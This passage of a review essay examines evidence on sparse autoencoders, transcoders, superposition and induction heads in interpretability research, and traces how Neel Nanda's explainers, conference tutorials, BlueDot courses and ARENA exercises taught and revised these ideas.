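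Automated scores have a related weakness. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, cites a control experiment by Heap and colleagues on networks with random weights. In several settings, SAEs got similar average scores on these networks and on trained ones, so a good score in those settings can't show that the SAE found anything the model had learned.

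The same control gave a different result in board games, where researchers know the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves, then tried to rebuild the board from the latents. Their best score was 0.85 out of 1, against 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random transformer, so the SAEs had recovered something the model learned. But linear probes, which are trained with labels, scored 0.98, which shows that the SAEs missed some of the board information in the model.

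Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and restricted the SAE instead. In some SAEs they let the directions move only slightly, and in others they froze the encoder or decoder at random values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.69 for detecting a named concept from a single latent, compared with 0.72.

These SAEs were only partly random, because training still adjusted their other weights and thresholds. The result also doesn't hold for every test. Makelov and colleagues used a task whose circuit in GPT-2 was already known, in which the model should predict "Ann" after "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". They checked whether editing a few latents could change the answer in the intended way, and an SAE with a random decoder did much worse than trained ones. This test is more informative than the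 automated descriptions, but it requires a task whose circuit researchers have already worked out.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) was an attempt to standardize such comparisons. It scores more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, and the results conflict. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated descriptions for every design, but worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka. A researcher who chose an SAE by its reconstruction score could therefore get a worse detector.

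Some of the measures are doubtful. Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's evaluations using synthetic data with known features. The audit included an ideal SAE that had a quarter of the true directions and always gave their exact values. Yet 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored better than the ideal SAE on a measure that tests whether removing latents also removes a misleading correlation. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin advised against using this measure and one other.

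### Detection and steering

Other researchers tested whether SAEs help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) used them for detecting concepts when labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or came from a different source than the test data. A ready-made vocabulary of concepts ought to be most useful in these conditions. In all four, classifiers built on SAE latents did worse on average than logistic regression on the model's activations, though they did better on some individual datasets. Adding the SAE classifiers to a collection of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results.

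Gallifant and colleagues (2025) had reported better results for SAEs than Kantamneni and colleagues did, but had compared SAE classifiers with ones that used only the activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the ordinary classifier a learned combination of information from all the tokens, the SAE's advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this result shows baselines matter but doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since the studies also differed in other ways.

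For steering, the best-known test is AxBench, by Wu and colleagues (2025). It tests how well different methods can make a model write about each of 500 concepts. A judge gives each output a score from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The benchmark combines the three with a harmonic mean, which punishes a low score heavily, so that 2, 2 and 0.5 combine to 1 and a single 0 makes the total 0. The average results were:

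| Method | Steering score |
| --- | --- |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Rank-one finetuning, a small learned change to the activations | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE latents | 0.165 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that takes the average activation on text containing the concept, subtracts the average on other text, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAE latents on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, so its lead over SAE latents is much less decisive than prompting's.

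AxBench chose latents by their automated labels, which may explain the low SAE score as much as the latents themselves do. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose them instead, SAE steering performed nearly as well as a standard finetuning method, though still worse than prompting. This is a fair defence of the latents, but part of the method's appeal was that it needed no labelled data.

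A test of language control by Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) is similarly ambiguous. They tried to make a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answer in a chosen language. Using differences in means, they scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two results came from different layers, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the SAE.

### Discovery instead of detection

All these tests start from a concept somebody has already named. For such concepts, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to consider probes or other supervised methods. They say SAEs were designed for exploratory discovery. A researcher can't train a probe for a concept nobody has thought of, but an SAE may have a latent for it, which someone looking through the latents might notice.

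The argument is a reply to the results on detection and steering, because an SAE that loses to a probe at finding French text might still reveal something unexpected. But there isn't yet much evidence for it. Shi and colleagues note that the comparisons on named concepts don't measure the benefit of discovery. One way to measure it would be to train a model to have an unusual hidden behavior and see whether people with an SAE find it sooner than equally skilled people without one.

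A candidate latent those people found may still miss some cases of the concept they want, because of absorption, or capture only a fragment of it, because of splitting. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing the latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether the effect is specific to that concept.

Passing the second check doesn't prove that the model normally works that way. Makelov and colleagues (2024) gave an example in which a researcher edits a direction with two parts. One part carries the concept but doesn't affect the output. The other can affect the output but is normally inactive. The edit passes the signal from the first part to the second, so the answer changes through a route the model wasn't using. This might satisfy a researcher who only wants to control the model, but it doesn't explain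 how the model normally produces its answer.

### The move to transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not the computation that produced them. If a researcher trains SAEs before and after an MLP layer, the influence of an earlier latent on a later one still passes through all the layer's neurons and changes from input to input.

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but takes the activation that goes into an MLP layer and learns to reproduce what comes out. It stands in for the layer, and connections between the latents of different transcoders become much simpler. The direct contribution of one latent to a later one is

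(activation of the earlier latent) × (its output direction · the later latent's input direction).

If the earlier latent's activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the earlier latent adds 0.6 to the later latent's input. The dot product is the same for every prompt, so a researcher can calculate it from the weights alone. But these are the transcoder's weights, which describe the model only as far as the transcoder imitates it well. The calculation also takes the attention patterns as given.

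Results conflict on whether transcoders imitate a model as well as SAEs do. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 and two other small models, but the Gemma Scope team found them strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both teams acknowledged that their results might reflect how carefully they had tuned each method.

Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extended the idea with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. In an 18-layer model, 61% of the weighted paths from input to output ran entirely through latents, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders of the same total size. The rest passed through terms that correct the transcoders' errors.

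With those corrections, and with attention patterns copied from the original run, the substitute matches the model exactly on a given prompt. This setup guarantees the match, so it isn't evidence that the latents explain the model. Barez and colleagues report that without the corrections, the substitute's top prediction agreed with the model's only about half the time. On the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers judged the method's explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

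Transcoders address a limitation of SAEs, but they still trade reconstruction accuracy against sparsity, and changing the target does not rule out feature splitting or absorption.

### How surveys describe the method

Bereska and Gavves wrote in 2024 that theoretical results support the ability of SAEs to uncover "true, disentangled features". One result they cite assumes that the data are made of sparse features with no negative values, which nobody had established for language models. They also acknowledged that evaluation is difficult when no one knows the true features.

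Rai and colleagues are more guarded, calling SAEs "a dominant approach" only for open-ended studies of features. They describe evaluating the latents as an open research challenge, and doubt that an SAE trained for reconstruction will find what the model relies on. An experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) supports this doubt. An ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one direction that varied a lot but, after the first token, barely affected the output. An SAE trained partly to preserve the model's output had two latents in that cluster.

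Specialist surveys vary in whether they keep more of the caveats than general ones. In the abstract of *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the method "particularly promising" because of its "ability to disentangle" features in superposition. The challenges they mention there are about implementation and scaling, which sound like engineering problems. Rai and Yao co-wrote both this survey and the more guarded general one. Lamsiyah and colleagues, writing a year and a half later, distinguish four claims that people can mean when they say an SAE "works": that it recovers the right structure, that its latents have accurate descriptions, that they reflect the model's own computation, and that they are useful for some task. Lamsiyah and colleagues had many more negative results to draw on, so the later date may explain the difference as much as their caution does.

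Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present the latents as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features", which is nearly the opposite of the 2024 wording. The advice ends a long discussion of dead, duplicated, absorbed, split and unstable features. But they introduce the method several pages earlier by writing, without qualification, that SAEs "extract monosemantic features from polysemantic model activations", so a student who looks up only the definition will get the stronger claim.

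Surveys from neighbouring areas seem to lose the caveats more often. Sawant and Krejčí's "units of meaning" and Greenspan and colleagues' "practical tool" are examples. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, Singh (2026) scored 21 attention methods for interpretability, partly by whether SAEs and other tools were available for them. Singh warns that the scores mainly reflect the available tools and are one person's estimates. But a method can still score higher because someone has trained SAEs for it, even if those SAEs would fail every test above.

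## How did explainers, reading courses and conference tutorials spread the ideas?

In 2023, someone new to mechanistic interpretability could start with a glossary, annotated reading list or video walkthrough made by researchers, instead of a lab article or a survey. Short online courses and conference tutorials drew on the same papers. Neel Nanda, who had co-written two of the lab articles at Anthropic, made several of these resources. In a February 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host introduced him as an independent researcher producing material to help build the field. These formats are less formal than a survey, so a writer can tell readers which parts of a paper to skip, but the material goes out of date quickly.

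### From a paper to a glossary entry

Nanda intended *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* as a "canonical source" for terms that were otherwise scattered across papers. Readers can look up a single term or read from the top for an overview of the field. It uses nested bullet points, usually with a definition first and examples, intuitions and doubts indented below, so readers who stop at the definition may miss the doubts.

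Nanda condenses a long article into one sentence, which defines superposition as a model representing more than n features in an n-dimensional activation space. Nanda is not yet claiming that any particular model fits this definition, and the claims come in the lines below it.

There he divides superposition into two kinds, which he named himself. Bottleneck superposition happens where a model only stores information or passes it on, as in the residual stream. Neuron superposition happens when an MLP layer computes with more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues had studied both storage and computation in their toy networks. Separate names make it harder to confuse evidence for one kind with evidence for the other.

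Nanda finds bottleneck superposition unsurprising. He argues that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions almost has to have more features than dimensions. This argument concerns real models, unlike the toy experiments, but it assumes that each token's identity is a separate feature. Sixteen yes-or-no properties can distinguish 65,536 tokens, so a model could in principle tell the whole vocabulary apart with far fewer features than dimensions. Real vocabularies are unlikely to divide that neatly, but the number of features still depends on what counts as a feature, as it did for the days of the week.

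Nanda keeps two important caveats. The first is that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, since rotation can cause them too, a point that some later surveys omit. The second is that it is "extremely unclear" whether the toy results carry over to real models. Elhage and colleagues had said this about their work in general, but Nanda puts it directly under a line about features forming tetrahedra, so it seems to apply only to the geometry.

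He then guesses that opposite pairs are the arrangement most likely to carry over. He also reasons that some superposition should always help a model, since there will always be another rare feature worth storing.

The entries on induction heads keep more of the technical detail. Nanda defines an induction head by both what it attends to and what it predicts, so an attention score tests only half of the definition. He uses a separate name, anti-induction heads, for heads that attend to the right token and then suppress it. He explains the pointer-arithmetic mechanism as well as the usual one.

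But Nanda is less careful about the evidence when he writes that induction heads "are crucial to in-context learning". He omits Olsson and colleagues' distinction between causal evidence in small models and correlational evidence in large ones, though he does explain that by in-context learning he means the fall in loss over the course of a text. In a separate entry on in-context learning, he writes more cautiously that it "seems to be driven by induction heads", but adds that few-shot learning is a specific instance of it. A reader who combines the entries could easily conclude that induction heads drive few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments later provided evidence against that conclusion.

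Nanda was more guarded in conversation. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether findings from small models would hold in very different future ones, Nanda said he was confused about that too. The main data on this question came from the induction-heads paper, which covered models of up to about 13 billion parameters, and he noted that GPT-3 had 175 billion.

### Reading lists, videos and software

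In 2024 Nanda published *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, which replaced his first list, from October 2022. For many of the papers he explains what to read closely and what to skim or skip. He thinks reading his notes may be about as useful as skimming the papers, so some readers will read the notes instead.

He adds a caveat to most of the lab articles. He thinks *A Mathematical Framework* somewhat overstates how fully researchers can understand tiny attention-only models. His main criticism of *Toy Models* is that it studies only toy models, and he advises skimming the geometry. *Towards Monosemanticity* covered a one-layer model, and he isn't surprised that its features are linear, because they feed straight into the output scores.

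Nanda's caveat about *Scaling Monosemanticity* was meant to correct a misunderstanding he had often seen. After Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which researchers used an SAE latent to make the model constantly refer to the Golden Gate Bridge, many people concluded that they needed an SAE for steering. Nanda told them they probably didn't, because the paper hadn't shown that SAEs were better than simpler methods or even prompting. The AxBench results later supported him.

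His introductions to each topic are more confident than his notes on the papers. Above the note on *Toy Models*, he describes superposition as a core principle of model internals. He recommends two later projects he worked on as evidence beyond toy models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, he, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons devoted to particular languages, such as French, but also evidence that many polysemantic neurons together detect compound terms such as "social security". In *Fact Finding*, he and colleagues at Google DeepMind failed to work out how a model stores facts, but found that it stored many more facts than it had neurons.

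Nanda's advice on the induction-heads paper leads readers away from some of the best evidence. He put the paper in a bonus section because he thought nothing important had properly built on it. He told readers to concentrate on the key concepts, the timing argument and the examples of translation and few-shot learning, and to get a rough idea of the methods. He said they could skip "all the rigour", which includes the detailed ablation evidence, the most direct evidence for small models. He did warn that one striking result, that induction heads form at about the same point in training in every model, was somewhat overblown. In his preliminary experiments, the timing seemed to depend on the learning rate and on how the model encodes positions.

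Elsewhere in the list, Nanda teaches readers to doubt results by grouping well-known papers with follow-ups that found flaws in them. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello. They could read the board from its activations with a non-linear probe but not with a linear one, which seemed to count against the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda then found that a linear probe worked if it tested whether each piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. He considers this real evidence for the hypothesis, because the hypothesis survived a serious attempt to refute it. But the result also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, since a linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong features.

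Nanda also recorded video walkthroughs of several papers. He suggests watching the one on *A Mathematical Framework* after reading the article, but recommends the one on induction heads as a more accessible introduction.

Nanda's software library, TransformerLens, helps students try the ideas for themselves. It names activations, so a student can record or replace one with a few lines of code. In an MLP layer, for example, "pre" refers to the neurons' values before the activation function and "post" to their values after it. Nanda also published small models through the library for people to study. The demonstration notebooks combine explanation with code that students can run and change, and the ARENA curriculum's exercises are based on the library.

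*How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 lines*, a tutorial meant to get people started in one weekend, links to Nanda's glossary for most of its terms, so readers who come for the code may also learn their definitions from him.

### What Nanda recommends now

Nanda wrote in a later note under the 2024 list that it "direly needs an update" because there had been a year and a half of progress and his own views had changed. He still thought that about a year of use justified the five to ten hours he had probably spent on it.

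His 2025 guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, warns newcomers against spending months reading papers before they write any code. He advises them to spend at most a month on the basics and then start on projects of one to five days. He lists four essential techniques: activation patching, linear probes, using SAEs, and looking at the inputs that activate something most strongly. He says readers need to know how to use an SAE but not how to train one.

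In one of the guide's exercises, students make a language model's writing happier by taking the difference between its mean activations on 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then adding it to the residual stream as the model writes. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. By then he considered SAEs overrated and no longer hoped the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models.

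The guide also suggests a new use for surveys. Students can put the survey by Ferrando and colleagues into a language model's context, describe each technique in their own words and ask the model for criticism. Nanda advises them to pretend that somebody else wrote the description, so that the model doesn't flatter them. This seems a good way to catch misunderstandings of the survey, but it may not reveal a caveat that the survey left out.

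Nanda hasn't updated all his older material to reflect his changed views. His first reading list opens with a notice that directs readers to the second. The glossary has no such notice at the top, and a student who finds it through a search engine will still read that induction heads are crucial to in-context learning.

### Conference tutorials

Tutorials brought the subject to researchers who worked on language models but not on interpretability. In March 2024, Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), from Tilburg University and the University of Amsterdam, taught *Transformer-specific Interpretability* at EACL, a computational linguistics conference held that year in Malta. People outside interpretability had often asked them which techniques to use. The presenters planned to spend most of the tutorial on other groups' work to give what they called an honest and broad overview.

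In Mohebbi and colleagues' three-hour tutorial, mechanistic and causal methods took up a half-hour lecture and a half-hour session with code notebooks. The lecture was to cover the residual stream, circuits, causal interventions and the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into predictions of the next token. Much of the remaining time was about context mixing, which measures how much each token's representation draws on the other tokens. The proposal listed superposition as a topic the tutorial would "potentially" cover, but it is not in the final schedule.

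*Toy Models* and the induction-heads paper appear only in the long list of suggested readings. The list also includes Todd and colleagues' paper on function vectors, the main rival to induction heads as an explanation of few-shot learning, but no SAE articles.

A few months later, at EACL's North American counterpart, Sarah Wiegreffe taught a session on the insides of transformers as part of *Explanation in the Era of LLMs* (2024). The terms "superposition" and "induction heads" don't appear in her slides, but she uses Anthropic's articles to explain SAEs in several of them. She describes the hypothesis that neurons respond to concepts as a group instead of individually. In her example, the activation for a cat splits into directions for properties such as "black" and "tabby".

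Wiegreffe names weaknesses in several other methods. She notes that activation patching relies on a strong assumption that different hidden states are independent. She also cites a test of 300 of the highest-scoring neuron descriptions written by GPT-4, which had an average F1 score of only about 0.6. F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one number with a maximum of 1.

Her notes on SAE features, by contrast, contain only favourable results: changing a feature changes the model's behaviour, and features look more interpretable than neurons. She may have added limitations aloud, and most of the negative findings came later, but *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which she cites, already included substantial caveats. Her closing list of drawbacks includes "illusion of understanding" and a lack of standard evaluation, but these could apply to any method in the session.

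In July 2025 Yao and Rai (2025) taught the *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models* at one of the largest machine learning conferences. The tutorial followed the outline of the survey they had co-written, including its roadmap for beginners, so, like the survey, it probably had no separate heading for superposition.

Other tutorials adapted the field to different audiences. In August 2024, Lindsey, Alleman and colleagues taught *Recent advances in interpretability of deep neural network models* at a computational neuroscience conference. Lindsey worked at Anthropic and the others at universities. In *Explain AI Models*, Zhang, Lakkaraju and Adebayo (2025) taught mechanistic interpretability alongside two older approaches, one that traces a model's output to parts of its input and one that traces it to the training data. They argued that all three approaches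 share techniques and differ mainly in perspective. ECIR's *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduced the field to information retrieval researchers, who had barely used it. Some of this material has also reached university courses. Ganguli's reading list for Stanford's *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI* includes the ICML tutorial and Nanda's guide and list of papers.

### BlueDot's courses

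Three of BlueDot Impact's online AI safety courses have a unit on interpretability. *Unit 4: Interpretability (201)* has *Toy Models* as core reading. The page is undated, but it lists none of the SAE articles, so it is probably the oldest of the three. *Unit 6: Mechanistic interpretability*, from the alignment course, includes *Scaling Monosemanticity*, so it must date from 2024 or later. *Unit 4: Understanding AI* is from the technical course as it stood in July 2026.

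| Reading | Alignment 201 | Alignment course | Technical course, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Core | Optional | Not listed |
| *A Mathematical Framework* | Optional | Not listed | Not listed |
| *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | Not listed | Optional | Not listed |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Not listed | Optional | Not listed |
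| *Zoom In* | Not listed | Core | Not listed |
| "Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability" | Not listed | Core | Core |
| "Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity" | Not listed | Core | Optional |
| "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" | Not listed | Core | Optional |
| "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" | Not listed | Not listed | Core |
| Time for core reading | 3 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours | 35 minutes |

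An Anthropic article moved from core to optional reading and then off the list, as introductions for newcomers replaced the originals. The number 201 suggests a more advanced course, so a different intended audience may explain part of the change. But the 2026 unit lists none of the lab articles, even as optional reading.

Critiques, by contrast, become more common from the first unit to the technical course. Judging by the titles, the first unit has none. The alignment course has one among its core items, and one of its 21 optional items has a related title, "How useful is mechanistic interpretability?" In the technical course, one of the four core items is a critique. Four of the five optional items also appear to be critiques, judging by their titles, including "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI".

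### Doubts about a claim and doubts about the field

BlueDot now conveys doubt mainly through separate critiques of interpretability research as a whole, while Nanda's reading list mostly attaches caveats to particular papers. Wiegreffe did some of both, but relied on general critiques when covering SAEs. The two approaches correct different mistakes. A student could accept that interpretability research won't make AI safer and still believe that induction heads explain few-shot learning, or that *Toy Models* found superposition in large language models. Knowing every caveat in the induction-heads paper, meanwhile, might not give a student any view on whether the field is worth pursuing.

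Some of BlueDot's students are presumably deciding whether to work on interpretability. A critique is more useful to them than Nanda's notes on individual papers, which can't settle that question. The alignment course serves these students well by putting "A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability" directly before the essay that argues against almost all of those theories.

A general critique is much less useful for judging a particular result. A student who has read both that SAEs are promising and that the whole quest is misguided still doesn't know that absorption can make a latent miss cases, unless one of the readings explains it. The 2026 unit also doesn't link to the original articles, where the student could look for the authors' own caveats.

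The alignment course did list a good remedy as optional reading, "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT". In this study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators saw patterns even in random directions. The critique rests on a single experiment, and it gives students a check they can apply to the next convincing feature they see.

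## How does ARENA turn a paper into an exercise?

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London for people who want to work on AI safety. Its students learn interpretability by rebuilding published results in code, including results on superposition, induction heads and sparse dictionary learning. Its founder, Callum McDougall, wrote much of the material. According to his biography, he spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. The course teaches results from both laboratories.

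Few people attend in person. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth run, in May and June 2026, and 26 people finished it. But the exercises are free online, and most people who use them probably never go to London. Kaieda (2026) counted 777 copies of the code that other people had made on GitHub by August 2026. Kaieda is a self-taught learner, and *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* is an unofficial log of working through the exercises.

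For its second run, in May and June 2023, ARENA drew on MLAB, an earlier machine learning bootcamp by Redwood Research, and on a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton. In the exercises that Anthropic published on the Transformer Circuits Thread alongside its 2021 article, readers set the individual weights of an attention head by hand so that it carries out a given algorithm, which shows that such a head is possible. ARENA's students mostly examine models that are already trained, where they can show that a head actually works that way.

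### Choosing a topic

McDougall writes in *How ARENA course material gets made* that he starts with something concrete, replicates it until he understands it, and then turns the replication into exercises. He has made every step work before students see an exercise, so they don't see the false starts that might have made them doubt the result.

He also wants each topic to be an active area of research, and gives causal tracing as an example of a topic he left out. Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching that researchers use to look for where a model stores a fact. They add noise to the name in a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restore one activation at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

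This rule suits a bootcamp whose students are looking for jobs, because they learn tools that researchers are using now. But the number of people working on a method is weak evidence that the method is sound. Sparse autoencoders easily met the standard in December 2023, two months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and most of the negative results came later. The rule also excludes methods that researchers have moved on from after finding what is wrong with them, though a student could learn a lot by reproducing both the original result and the objection to it.

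ARENA seems to use the rule to add material but not to remove it. In 2023, ARENA listed five research topics among the highlights of its interpretability chapter: induction heads, superposition, a GPT-2 circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence, a classifier for strings of brackets, and modular arithmetic. All five were still in the chapter in August 2026. A topic that researchers lose interest in therefore stays online, where self-taught students can still find it, though it may get less time in the taught course.

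### The chapter in 2026

Kaieda lists twelve exercise sets in the chapter on interpretability, the largest of five:

| Numbers | Exercise sets |
| --- | --- |
| 1.1 and 1.2 | Building a transformer; introduction to mechanistic interpretability, including induction heads |
| 1.3.1 to 1.3.4 | Linear probes; function vectors and steering; interpretability with SAEs; activation oracles |
| 1.4.1 and 1.4.2 | Indirect object identification; SAE circuits |
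| 1.5.1 to 1.5.4 | Bracket classifier; modular arithmetic; a model that plays Othello; superposition and SAEs |

The main page of ARENA's code describes everything after the first two sets as optional. Kaieda was not sure this was up to date, since the course website doesn't mark any set as required or optional. But the course was already divided this way in 2023, when students spent four compulsory days on transformers and induction heads, then four days on whatever interested them. BlueDot's *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability*, an undated unit that hosts ARENA's material, likewise lists induction heads among its core resources and superposition and SAEs among its optional ones.

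Of the three ideas, then, induction heads are the only one that every student is supposed to meet.

### Finding an induction head

In this set, students use the TransformerLens library to look for induction heads in a two-layer transformer. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial guide, orders the work from weaker to stronger evidence. Students look for clues in attention patterns, then use attribution to measure how much each part contributes, and finally examine the weights to find the mechanism.

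To look for induction heads, a student runs the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens and plots each head's attention as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. An induction head's grid has a bright diagonal stripe, and the average attention along that stripe is the usual induction score.

For attribution, the student uses the fact that the model's output is a sum of contributions from its parts, including each attention head. If the correct token gets a score of 8 and one head supplied 6 of it, that head was important to the prediction. The attention stripe can't show this, since a head may attend to the right token and do nothing useful with it.

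In the last step the student looks at the weights. According to Kaieda, students analyse the heads' query-key and output-value circuits and calculate composition scores, which measure how strongly one head's output feeds into another. Write P for the earlier head's output-value matrix, W_QK for the later head's query-key matrix, and ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score for K-composition, in which the earlier head feeds the later head's keys, is then

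‖W_QK Pᵀ‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖P‖).

The score is 1 if the earlier head writes only to one dimension of the stream and the later head's keys read only from that dimension, and 0 if the keys read only from a different dimension. Heads with random weights score about 1/√d for a stream with d dimensions, which is about 0.036 for 768 dimensions. A score of 0.03 is therefore no evidence of a connection, while a score of 0.2 would be well above chance.

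This is a good exercise partly because Elhage and colleagues made a mistake at the same point, in the diagram they later corrected. Students who calculate the scores themselves can notice such an error much more easily than those who copy the diagram onto a slide.

Students also reach a sound conclusion. They have three kinds of evidence that certain heads in this model are induction heads and that those heads depend on a previous-token head. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* (2023), by a learner who spent most of eight hours' work on ARENA's material, defines an induction head as one that attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token and then predicts it. This definition includes both halves of the behavioural test and doesn't attribute in-context learning in general to the heads.

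Students who stop after the compulsory sets will not have tested that larger claim. ARENA's exercise on function vectors is one of the later sets. A student who did both could compare the two explanations of few-shot learning on the same model, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

### Training the toy model of superposition

McDougall wrote this material for ARENA's third run, held in January and February 2024. *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* (McDougall, 2023) divides it into seven sets of exercises. The first three cover what he considered the key ideas of *Toy Models of Superposition*, the next two are extensions, and the last two are about SAEs.

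Students write the small network, train it on made-up features and vary how sparse the features are. With five features and two dimensions, they can plot each feature's direction as an arrow. When features are rare, the five arrows form a regular pentagon, a result Kaieda reproduced on an ordinary computer. When features are too common for the network to store them all, it usually drops the less important ones first. Students then make features occur together, or never together, and see how the arrows move.

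In a further set of exercises, McDougall changes the network so that individual neurons matter. He describes the earlier networks as "models of superposition in the residual stream" and this one as modelling superposition in the MLP layer. He thereby assumes that superposition occurs in both places. When he revised the description in 2024, he called the toy networks analogues instead, which is a slightly weaker claim. In both versions of the description, he states without qualification that most features in real models are anticorrelated, since any one input contains only a few of them, which is plausible but hard to check.

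ARENA recommends that students read the first part of *Toy Models*, which includes the original caveat about real networks. Students who go straight to the code, as many presumably do, may remember only the pentagon.

In the comments under McDougall's 2023 post, a reader asked how "importance" would work in a real model. McDougall replied that it stands for how much a feature reduces the loss when it is present, and that Anthropic had included it to make the toy model more realistic. He had given every feature the same importance in the SAE exercises, which makes the task easier to understand but leaves out one of the two things that determined which features the original networks stored.

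### Training and inspecting SAEs

The SAE exercises start with the same toy networks. Students train a sparse autoencoder on the two-dimensional activations and try to recover the five feature directions. They also learn to reset latents that have stopped activating, so that these can still learn a feature. By the end of the exercises, the SAE recovers all five features.

This shows students what the method is for and why a low reconstruction error is not enough. Suppose the pentagon has one arrow pointing straight up, and an SAE learns four latents that point up, down, left and right. It can rebuild any point in the plane perfectly using at most two of them. But the "up" latent responds to three of the five features and the others to two each, so none of them stands for a single feature. The sparsity penalty favours latents that do. If every direction has length 1, the four latents need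 a total activation of about 1.26 to represent the pentagon's upper-right arrow, while a latent pointing along that arrow needs only 1. A student who sets the penalty too low could get zero error with latents that don't match individual features.

Students can catch this in the toy model because they chose the features, but not in the next exercise, which uses an SAE trained on a language model. One latent in that SAE activates on a left bracket after code for the web framework Django and predicts the token "django". McDougall thought such a latent would reduce the loss a lot because it was so often right when strongly active. Another latent often pushed the model towards something incorrect, and he suggested other features might balance it out.

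McDougall greatly expanded the exercises for ARENA's fourth run, in September and October 2024. In the expanded version, students rebuild the displays that researchers use to inspect latents, search for latents involved in a known GPT-2 circuit, and work with transcoders. They also study examples of SAE training on several models, including Google's Gemma 2B and the model that plays Othello. Students can check an SAE against the known circuit or the Othello board. For Gemma, they can compare their output with the solutions, but a match shows only that their code works as McDougall's did.

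Self-taught students may see more of the easy cases than the hard ones. Kaieda had worked on the toy exercises but had not yet started the set on language models. Two of the software packages for that set had failed to install, and Kaieda advised people with too little memory to skip the parts that use Gemma. The method works best on the toy model, which needs neither a large computer nor those packages.

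### What changed between versions

| Version | Superposition | SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second run, 2023 | An optional topic | Not among the highlights |
| Third run, early 2024 | Five sets of exercises | Two sets of exercises |
| Fourth run, late 2024 | Set 1.3.1 and a short, skippable opening to 1.3.2 | Most of set 1.3.2 |
| August 2026 | Part of set 1.5.4 | Sets 1.3.3 and 1.4.2, and part of 1.5.4 |

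In 2024, McDougall recommended the SAE set to most people as a complete introduction to both subjects. He had cut the feature geometry from its opening, and he told readers they could probably skip the opening if they wanted to start on real language models. Readers who skipped it would learn to use SAEs without examining the hypothesis that had motivated them.

ARENA's current numbering separates superposition and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more sensibly. Superposition is now grouped with other exercises on small models with specific tasks, such as bracket strings and modular arithmetic, which makes it harder to mistake for an established fact about large models. The main SAE set comes after linear probes and function vectors, two other ways to find or change what a model represents.

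ARENA made its largest ever expansion in early 2026, after the main negative results on SAEs. It announced new interpretability exercises on linear probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to a particular output. It also planned material on "pragmatic interpretability", and McDougall wrote a separate chapter on alignment science. In the announcement, ARENA gave the general reason that state-of-the-art techniques can become obsolete within months. It didn't mention the SAE results or list any deletions.

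ARENA has responded to changes in the field by adding alternatives to SAEs while keeping the SAE exercises. In some ways it teaches more sparse dictionary learning than before, since attribution graphs usually rely on transcoders, which also learn sparse dictionaries. But a student can now train a probe and inspect an SAE in the same group of exercises, and so could repeat the comparison in which probes often outperformed SAEs.

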